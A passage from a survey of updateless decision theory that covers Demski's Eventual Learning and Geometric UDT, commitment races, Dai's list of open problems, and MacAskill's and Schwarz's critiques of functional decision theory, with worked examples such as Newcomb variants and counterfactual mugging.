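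In his 2024 defence, Demski suggests a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent chooses as an updateless agent would, but its prior includes everything it had observed up to some earlier date. That date keeps moving forward, so the agent eventually updates on every fact. With a delay of 50 weeks, it would pay Omega about 50 times over the same toss and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, it could go on paying.

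By the original prior, each refusal gives up $4,950, so at the start the agent would pay to prevent itself from ever stopping. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that an agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, without claiming that rationality requires Eventual Learning. However, people who apply updateless theories to a problem usually assume that the agent has learned what the problem is.

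Demski's main argument concerns people who want to build an updateless AI system with their own prior but can't tell which of two priors is theirs. Using one of them would lead to disaster by their standards, so they would want the system to find out which prior is right and use it, even if that makes it updateful about that question. He thinks that people adopting an updateless theory for themselves are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior to endorse.

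A critic replied that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe for an agent, because another agent might punish it even for updating on which prior it endorses. Demski accepted that no method works in every case. He hoped for a compromise in which the agent accepts Omega's offer only some of the time.

Another objection is that an agent that updates even partly has a reason to make itself fully updateless. Demski answered in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would not modify themselves. The sketches he and colleagues published in 2025 supply some, under the assumptions described earlier. A reader of the 2024 post doubted that those assumptions hold for updateless EDT, because an early decision and a later one can correlate with different things. A person's decision about how to program an AI system may correlate with other people's decisions, while the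 system's decision a thousand years later may correlate more with those of other AI systems. The person might then not want the system to act on the correlations it sees, even if both use the same prior.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* turns compromise into an explicit rule. Demski's example is an AI system that has to learn whether people value puppies or rainbows. Its prior assigns each hypothesis a probability of one half, and it will observe which is true within seconds. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows.

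If people care only about the world they live in, an updateless system makes whatever they turn out to value. But they might also care about what the system *would have* made if the other hypothesis had been true. Demski calls hypotheses under which people care about other worlds in this way "nosy neighbours". The table gives the prior expected utility of each policy. The last column assumes that people care equally about both worlds.

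| Policy | Values cover one's own world | Values cover both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Whichever people do not value | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, an updateless system makes rainbows even after learning beyond doubt that people value puppies.

Demski's rule treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. Their fallback, if they reach no agreement, is the policy π₀ that an updating agent would follow. The system then picks the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses h, of the gains

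E[U | π, h] − E[U | π₀, h],

where no gain may be negative. (As one reader pointed out, two losses would otherwise multiply to a positive number.) A variant gives more weight to the gains of more probable hypotheses.

In the puppy example, the fallback is to make whatever people value, which gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. More puppies would mean fewer rainbows, so no trade would benefit both hypotheses and the system keeps the fallback. Suppose instead that each hypothesis got 50 when its product was made in its own world and 100 when the same product was made in the other world. The system would then make each product in the other world, because that would raise both hypotheses from 50 to 100.

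Geometric UDT's policy has lower expected utility by the agent's honest prior, 95 instead of 100 in the original example. It does maximise expected utility by some other prior, here one that gives the puppy hypothesis about 53%. One reader thought that the system should make only rainbows, since it would be acting for people who care about both worlds equally and rainbows take fewer resources. Demski replied that his rule is better by people's true values, whatever those are. This is true compared with an updating agent, because no hypothesis can do worse than the fallback, but not compared with the ordinary updateless policy, which gives people 200 if they value rainbows, while Geometric UDT gives them 100.

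The rule also breaks down when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Whatever helps one hurts the other, so the product of the gains can never be above zero, even if every other hypothesis could benefit. If every hypothesis has an opposite, nothing can improve on the fallback for all of them. Demski says this would be common with machine learning methods and suggests that the agent might satisfy only a winning coalition of hypotheses.

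How the agent divides its prior into hypotheses also matters. In counterfactual mugging, if heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, paying leaves the tails hypothesis $100 below its fallback, so the agent refuses. If one hypothesis covers both results, the agent pays. Demski had pointed out in a 2024 post that the branch that loses money gains nothing from an agreement. In a toy calculation from that post, Omega visits five times, the agent starts with $500, and each branch would have nothing without an agreement. Paying k times leaves $500 + $10,000k in one branch and $500 − $100k in the other. The product of these two amounts is highest at k = 2, so the agent pays twice. If the fallback were refusal instead, each branch would already have $500, and the agent would never pay.

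### Commitment races

Choosing from a prior is especially risky when other agents are also deciding how much to ignore. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone maliciously created their situation. Such an agent will give way to anyone who has already committed to acting aggressively. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the others, and the results can be disastrous if several commit too early.

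In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins against anyone who is still deciding. Suppose two drivers have Alice's payoffs, and each will have to swerve and lose 1 unless it commits first. A driver who thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has also committed expects to lose 0.5 by committing, so it commits. If both drivers reason this way, they crash and lose 10 each.

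An agent can put itself at a disadvantage by thinking hard about the other driver, as well as by waiting to see what that driver does. It may conclude that its opponent will be aggressive, and then find that giving way is its best response. It therefore has a reason to commit before thinking. In a passage that Soto quotes, Demski calls the meeting of two fully updateless agents "a race to make the most uninformed decision". In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he had already concluded that UDT offers no conceptual tools for coordination between several agents, and suspected that this was connected to its trouble with logical uncertainty.

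Soto thinks updateless commitments might make such conflicts worse. He was responding to a common claim that superintelligent AI systems will avoid them because they will be updateless. In his view, an agent that commits on its prior makes a large bet that its opponents will give way, while one that updates can at least choose its best response and avoid the crash. Updating agents might still lose most of their resources to opponents who exploit this, and he does not claim to know which kind would survive longer.

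One reader replied that these commitments only help against opponents who can predict the agent better than chance, and that an agent can make itself hard to predict, for example by using random numbers. Being unpredictable protects an agent from exploitation but does not help it win at Chicken, because a commitment only works on opponents who can foresee it. In a related discussion, another contributor suggested a policy under which the other side does best by accepting an outcome the agent considers fair. Alice might agree to swerve half the time and dare against anyone who demands more. The other side then gains nothing by committing to a tougher demand, as long as both have similar ideas of fairness.

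The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist such pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. On 16 April its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The post now claims only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

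Macé and colleagues developed open-minded updatelessness partly because they feared that early AI systems would commit under this pressure before thinking of important possibilities. But the same pressure may work against open-mindedness, because a fixed policy may be easier for other agents to simulate than one that changes with new ideas, and therefore a more effective commitment.

### Dai's list of 2023

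In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was not sure UDT was even on the right track. He thought its supporters might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as a source of new puzzles instead of as a clear advance. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory, and he knew of no definitive solution to any of these seven problems:

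- **Values that refer to oneself.** People care about what happens to *them*, but an agent with such values may want to change them. UDT avoids this only by assuming a utility function that cannot express them.
- **Commitment races in logical time.** An agent can get ahead by committing before it has worked something out, whatever the clock shows, and nobody knows how to make logical updatelessness work.
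- **Self-location.** UDT treats different ways of reasoning about where one is as different preferences, without explaining where these preferences come from.
- **Mixed populations.** CDT agents can do better than the UDT agents around them.
- **Game theory.** Games between UDT agents are generally more confusing than games between CDT agents.
- **Human beings.** UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do, so it is unclear how they should reason about correlations between their choices and other people's.
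- **Logical conditionals and counterfactuals.** Nobody has settled how to define them, or whether the definitions would lead to sensible decisions.

Suppose the mixed population is 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents, and nobody can tell which is which. They meet in random pairs to play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once, in which mutual cooperation pays $2 each and defecting against a cooperator pays $3. The UDT agents cooperate and average 0.9 × $2 = $1.80, compared with $1 if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $1 = $2.80.

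## Whether updating and updateless theories answer the same question

An EDT agent that has seen tails keeps its $100, while an updateless agent hands it to Omega. Some writers think that both theories can be right. On their view, ordinary EDT identifies the best act now and updateless EDT identifies the best policy to have, so nothing in EDT needs correcting. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the dispute as at an impasse and notes that many people have attributed it to a difference of aim.

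### Evaluating acts and evaluating agents

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early, than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT on the grounds that FDT agents do well over their lives, which is a reason to use FDT as a decision procedure. MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT.

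He prefers to apply a single standard, expected utility, separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a causal version of this view can recommend defecting but also being a person who cooperates, for example because others can tell what someone is like and choose whom to deal with. Cooperating is then an irrational act, although it comes from a disposition that is rational to have.

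MacAskill's main example is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that it would take Right. She left a note saying she predicted Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Nobody else is left in the universe, so the choice cannot affect the agent's reputation. CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left because, judged by the prior probabilities, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks that when an agent is certain what each act will bring, any plausible theory must tell it to take the act with the highest utility.

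In a comment under the post, Demski compared this complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has no choice left after losing, whereas the agent looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live.

Dai pointed out that the answer depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, even an updateless agent takes Right when it sees one, because its policy of taking Left when Left is empty is enough to keep the bomb away. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. Someone who doesn't care about their copies might then take Right, reasoning that the choice makes no difference to a simulation that is about to end but could kill a real person. Dai acknowledged that UDT cannot represent such values.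 A reader replied that this person would have committed to Left before looking. Dai wasn't sure what to say to someone who answered that they had made no such commitment.

MacAskill also objected to judging choices by the prior, arguing that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then discovered that she prefers hummus should choose hummus. Demski replied that an updateless agent compares policies, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" is better than "always choose avocado" even when judged by the prior.

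### Action theory and policy theory

Cole Wyeth makes a similar distinction in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. An action theory identifies the best action for a decision maker while ignoring the decision maker's internal workings, and his example is CDT. A policy theory identifies the best policy when the environment may respond to the policy itself, as Newcomb's predictor does. An agent theory, which nobody has yet worked out, would explain how to build the best physical agent. In a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, he adds that an agent theory would take into account the limits on the agent's computing power.

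Wyeth considers the debate between CDT and EDT silly in several ways, partly because EDT is only "sometimes a policy theory". He is referring to the whole-policy version from Everitt and colleagues, which also updates, so his distinction differs from the one between updating and updateless theories. He thinks agent theory should eventually decide between CDT and EDT, so he does not simply hold that both sides are right.

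The view that Demski attributes to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations, is more relevant here. As Demski understands him, Herrmann thinks that UDT applies EDT's standard to policies instead of acts. On this view, the two theories give different answers because they address different questions.

Even when there is no update, the plan that CDT ranks best can start with an act that it does not rank best. In the blog post *A plan you shouldn't follow*, Schwarz describes an agent that can go through a left door to a box containing $7, or through a right door to a room with a closed black box and a closed white box. A psychologist has put $10 in the box that she thinks the agent would take in that room, and nothing in the other. Suppose a CDT agent thinks each box equally likely to hold the money. Going right and taking the black box is then worth $5 to it, and so is going right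 and taking the white box, so its best plan is to go left. But if it considers only which door to use, and treats its later choice as something to predict, it expects to pick the box with the money. Going right is then worth nearly $10, so its best act is to go right.

### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that an act is not made rational by the fact that agents who perform acts of that kind do well. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nothing like this will ever happen again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this person has already been blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He calls the refusal insane, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

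Schwarz also questions what it means for FDT agents to do better. Among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account. But the engineer could also keep CDT and give the agent enough pride to prefer ruin to paying, which would make refusing rational by CDT's standard.

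FDT agents can do badly even over a lifetime. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent remains childless and avoids that misery.

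In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz allows that a rational agent might end up taking one box because it bound itself to do so before the prediction. On this account, the rational choice was to bind itself, and when the boxes arrive the agent carries out its plan without making a decision.

### Putting a procedure into a problem

In his 2026 essay *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against treating updating and updateless theories as answers to separate questions. He starts by distinguishing three views of what decision theory is for. On the *advice stance*, a theorist tells someone who already faces a choice what to do. On the *design stance*, a theorist looks for a decision procedure that would work well if built into an agent. On the *naturalist stance*, a theorist explains the agents we find in the world.

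An adviser needs to know only the agent's present beliefs and values and the acts available to it, which Demski together calls a decision point. He argues that this is too little information to show whether a problem makes sense. If everyone in the smoking lesion problem followed CDT, everyone would smoke and the correlation would disappear, as it does when everyone follows EDT. But the agent's beliefs are consistent with each other, so we can see the fault only when we ask how a CDT agent could get into this situation.

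Demski therefore defines two functions:

- A *decision procedure* takes a decision point and returns an act.
- A *decision problem* takes a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly at random, along with how good that world is for the agent.

The problem can call the procedure at several decision points, including imaginary ones, to produce a world, but it cannot read the procedure's source code. In transparent Newcomb, for example, it can call the procedure with a full box as the observation, fill the box according to the output, and then call the procedure again with what the agent actually sees.

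This last restriction helps answer a complaint by both MacAskill and Schwarz that supporters of FDT claim it does best in "fair" problems without giving an independent definition of fairness. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post from June 2026, describes a hypothetical government that tortures anyone who thinks FDT is correct. A reader replied that one could invent such a punishment for any theory. Demski's definition excludes these cases because the outcome can depend only on what the agent would do at decision points, not on which theory it believes.

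### Two kinds of calibration

An agent's beliefs are calibrated if they match what happens. Demski gives two ways to make this precise for a decision problem that contains a particular procedure. In both, each call to the procedure depends only on what the agent is shown at that moment, with no memory of earlier calls.

*Observation calibration* compares an agent's beliefs with what happens over many runs of the problem. The beliefs the agent has when it makes an observation must match the frequencies in the worlds where that observation is true. The condition doesn't apply to observations that are never true. Transparent Newcomb passes for both one-boxers and two-boxers, because whenever an agent really sees a full box, the box is full. The smoking lesion fails for CDT, because the correlation the agent believes in is missing from the worlds the problem produces.

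Applied strictly, this condition makes an agent certain of its own act, so EDT again cannot assign values to the alternatives. Demski suggests random exploration, or requiring calibration only for beliefs about things other than the agent's own act.

*Subjective-state calibration* requires the procedure's beliefs to match the frequencies across every occasion on which the problem calls it with those beliefs, whether the situation is real or imaginary. Suppose a 99% accurate predictor always begins by calling the procedure with an imaginary full box. In 100 runs, a one-boxer gets 100 imaginary calls and about 99 real ones, so when it seems to see a full box, it should assign about a 50% probability to the box being real. A two-boxer gets about one real call for every 100 imaginary ones, so it should assign about 1%. (Counting calls equally is similar to SIA, and Demski dislikes having to build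 such a choice into the definition.) An agent with these beliefs can take one box after updating, because its choice may be the one that leads the predictor to fill the box.

In an exchange about Schwarz's post, a reader argued that someone facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical version of themselves, whose refusal prevents the real blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real. Observation calibration allows him to be sure, but subjective-state calibration doesn't if the blackmailer's predictions involve asking a version of him with the same beliefs.

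Demski admits that calibration isn't always realistic, since agents can be badly mistaken and learning doesn't always correct them. David Lewis argued that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know themselves well. Demski replies that an adviser may have to deal with such people, but a designer has no reason to build such a flaw into an agent.

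### Readers' doubts about transparent Newcomb

Demski considers transparent Newcomb well defined and the smoking lesion problem defective. One reader of the essay had the opposite intuition, reasoning that the lesion is only partly correlated with smoking, so a person can have a strong urge to smoke and still resist it. But if a perfect and honest predictor has filled the box, the reader argued, taking both boxes contradicts the problem's description and should not count as an option.

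A fallible predictor avoids this difficulty, and Demski mentions such a version in a note. With a perfect predictor, the objection exposes a real gap in observation calibration. A two-boxer never really sees a full box, so the condition doesn't limit what it believes when the problem calls it with an imaginary one, even though its response to that call leaves the box empty.

Another reader found a mistake in Demski's example. The predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but Demski recommends leaving the small box even when the large one is empty. The reader is right that the agent should take the small box in that case, because doing so doesn't affect the prediction. The recommendation would make sense if the predictor considered the response to an empty box. The mistake doesn't affect Demski's general argument, which works just as well for an agent that sees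 a full box.

### Best for each problem, but not for all

Demski claims that UDT is optimal for any single observation-calibrated problem. The reason is that when the problem has no access to the agent's source code, two procedures that respond the same way to every observation produce the same worlds with the same probabilities, so only the policy matters. An updateless agent whose prior matches the problem's probabilities ranks policies by their average results and picks the one with the highest average.

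The agent needs the right prior for this, but a decision point contains only its updated beliefs. Schwarz's case of Newcomb's Revenge illustrates the difficulty. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take *both* boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but doing so gets $1,001,000 for agents who would two-box in the ordinary problem and $1,000 for those who would one-box.

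Schwarz thinks this problem is no less fair than the original. Demski's definition allows it too, since the demon only needs to know what the agent would do at another decision point. The best response to Newcomb's problem is to take one box if the agent is really facing it, and both if the demon is only imagining the agent facing it. The agent's beliefs are the same in both cases, and a procedure must return the same act whenever it gets the same decision point, so no procedure can be optimal for both problems. If the agent is equally likely to face either, and both predictions are 99% accurate, two-boxers do better by $500 on average.

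One of Schwarz's readers replied that situations like Newcomb's problem come up constantly, because people decide whom to trust by judging character. The reader added that demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. Both claims may be true, but they are claims about the world that the agent must put into its prior.

Demski considers it a real disadvantage that UDT needs to be given a prior. He says CDT and EDT are optimal for fewer problems but don't need this extra information. He suggests that a decision point could include the agent's prior along with its updated beliefs, which would also allow the agent to revise the prior.

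### Whether average results settle the matter

Demski thinks that someone who accepts two premises can no longer say that UDT and EDT answer different questions. The first premise is that observation calibration is better because it covers more problems. The second is that we should judge a procedure by its average result.

Demski supports the first by citing superconditioning, a method that treats almost any change of belief as Bayesian updating in a larger space of possibilities. Under this method, nearly every problem that is subjective-state calibrated also counts as observation calibrated. The reverse seems to require limits on what predictors can do, though Demski says he might come to think the two conditions cover the same problems.

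The dispute is over the second premise. The averages below are for transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor. Both agents take both boxes if box B is empty.

| | One-boxer | Two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| How often box B is full | 99% | 1% |
| Average when box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Average when box B is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over all cases | $990,010 | $11,000 |

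The two-boxer does at least as well as the one-boxer whatever it sees, but does much worse overall because it rarely sees a full box. Demski compares theories by the overall average. In the comments under his post, Schwarz proposes comparing them by their results across decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", which amounts to using the two rows above the average. Schwarz says he can't prove his test is better.

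Judging a procedure by its overall average therefore assumes what is in dispute, because that average is an expected utility calculated from the prior, which is what an updateless agent maximises. Demski's definition of a decision problem doesn't require this standard. A two-boxer could agree that every problem needs an account of how agents get into it, check that the agent's beliefs are calibrated, and still judge each act by its results only in the cases where the agent observes what it actually observed.

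The design stance makes the overall average the natural choice, since a designer usually has to build the agent before anyone makes a prediction about it. But MacAskill and Schwarz accept that one can ask which agent it is best to build or to be. They deny that the answer determines which act is rational for an agent that already exists. Game theory distinguishes the same two standards, since a strategy can be optimal for a game as a whole without being optimal from each later point onwards. Demski himself has described UDT as dropping the second requirement.

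### Choices that work against each other

Demski's other argument doesn't depend on average results. He had already rejected a strict separation of levels in his replies to MacAskill, writing that the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best actions. In *Coherent Care*, he supports this with examples of agents in nature. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. On this view, something is an agent because its many parts and decisions mostly serve shared purposes. Good advice to an agent should therefore not set its decisions against each other.

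An EDT agent's decisions can conflict in this way. Before Omega tosses the coin, the agent would pay to bind itself. After seeing tails, it would pay up to $100 to escape that commitment. Someone who calls binding the best act before the toss and escaping the best act after seeing tails is giving the same agent two pieces of advice that work against each other.

How much this rules out depends on what counts as conflict. Demski first suggests that a procedure involves conflict if some alternative would be better for at least one of the agent's decision points and worse for none. Under this definition, accepting the bets that cost Sleeping Beauty $2 however the coin lands involves conflict, because refusing them all would leave her better off on Sunday and at every awakening. But refusing to pay Omega does not, because any policy that includes paying on tails is worse from the point of view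 of the agent that has seen tails.

Demski's second suggestion, which he has not fully worked out, borrows the hypotheses of *Geometric UDT*. Here they are hypotheses about what the agent might turn out to care about. The agent must choose a policy that no alternative beats under one hypothesis without being worse under another. As before, how finely the agent divides the worlds determines how updateless it should be. An agent that wants money only in the real world can treat its uncertainty about Omega's toss as part of its uncertainty about what it cares about. Demski allows such an agent to refuse to pay.

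An EDT agent with these values can therefore keep its $100 without working against itself. The argument does count against an agent that refuses to pay because it has seen tails, even though it cares about both results of the toss in proportion to their prior probabilities. For that agent, the best act on tails depends on what paying would achieve on heads, so it must consider the policy when choosing the act.
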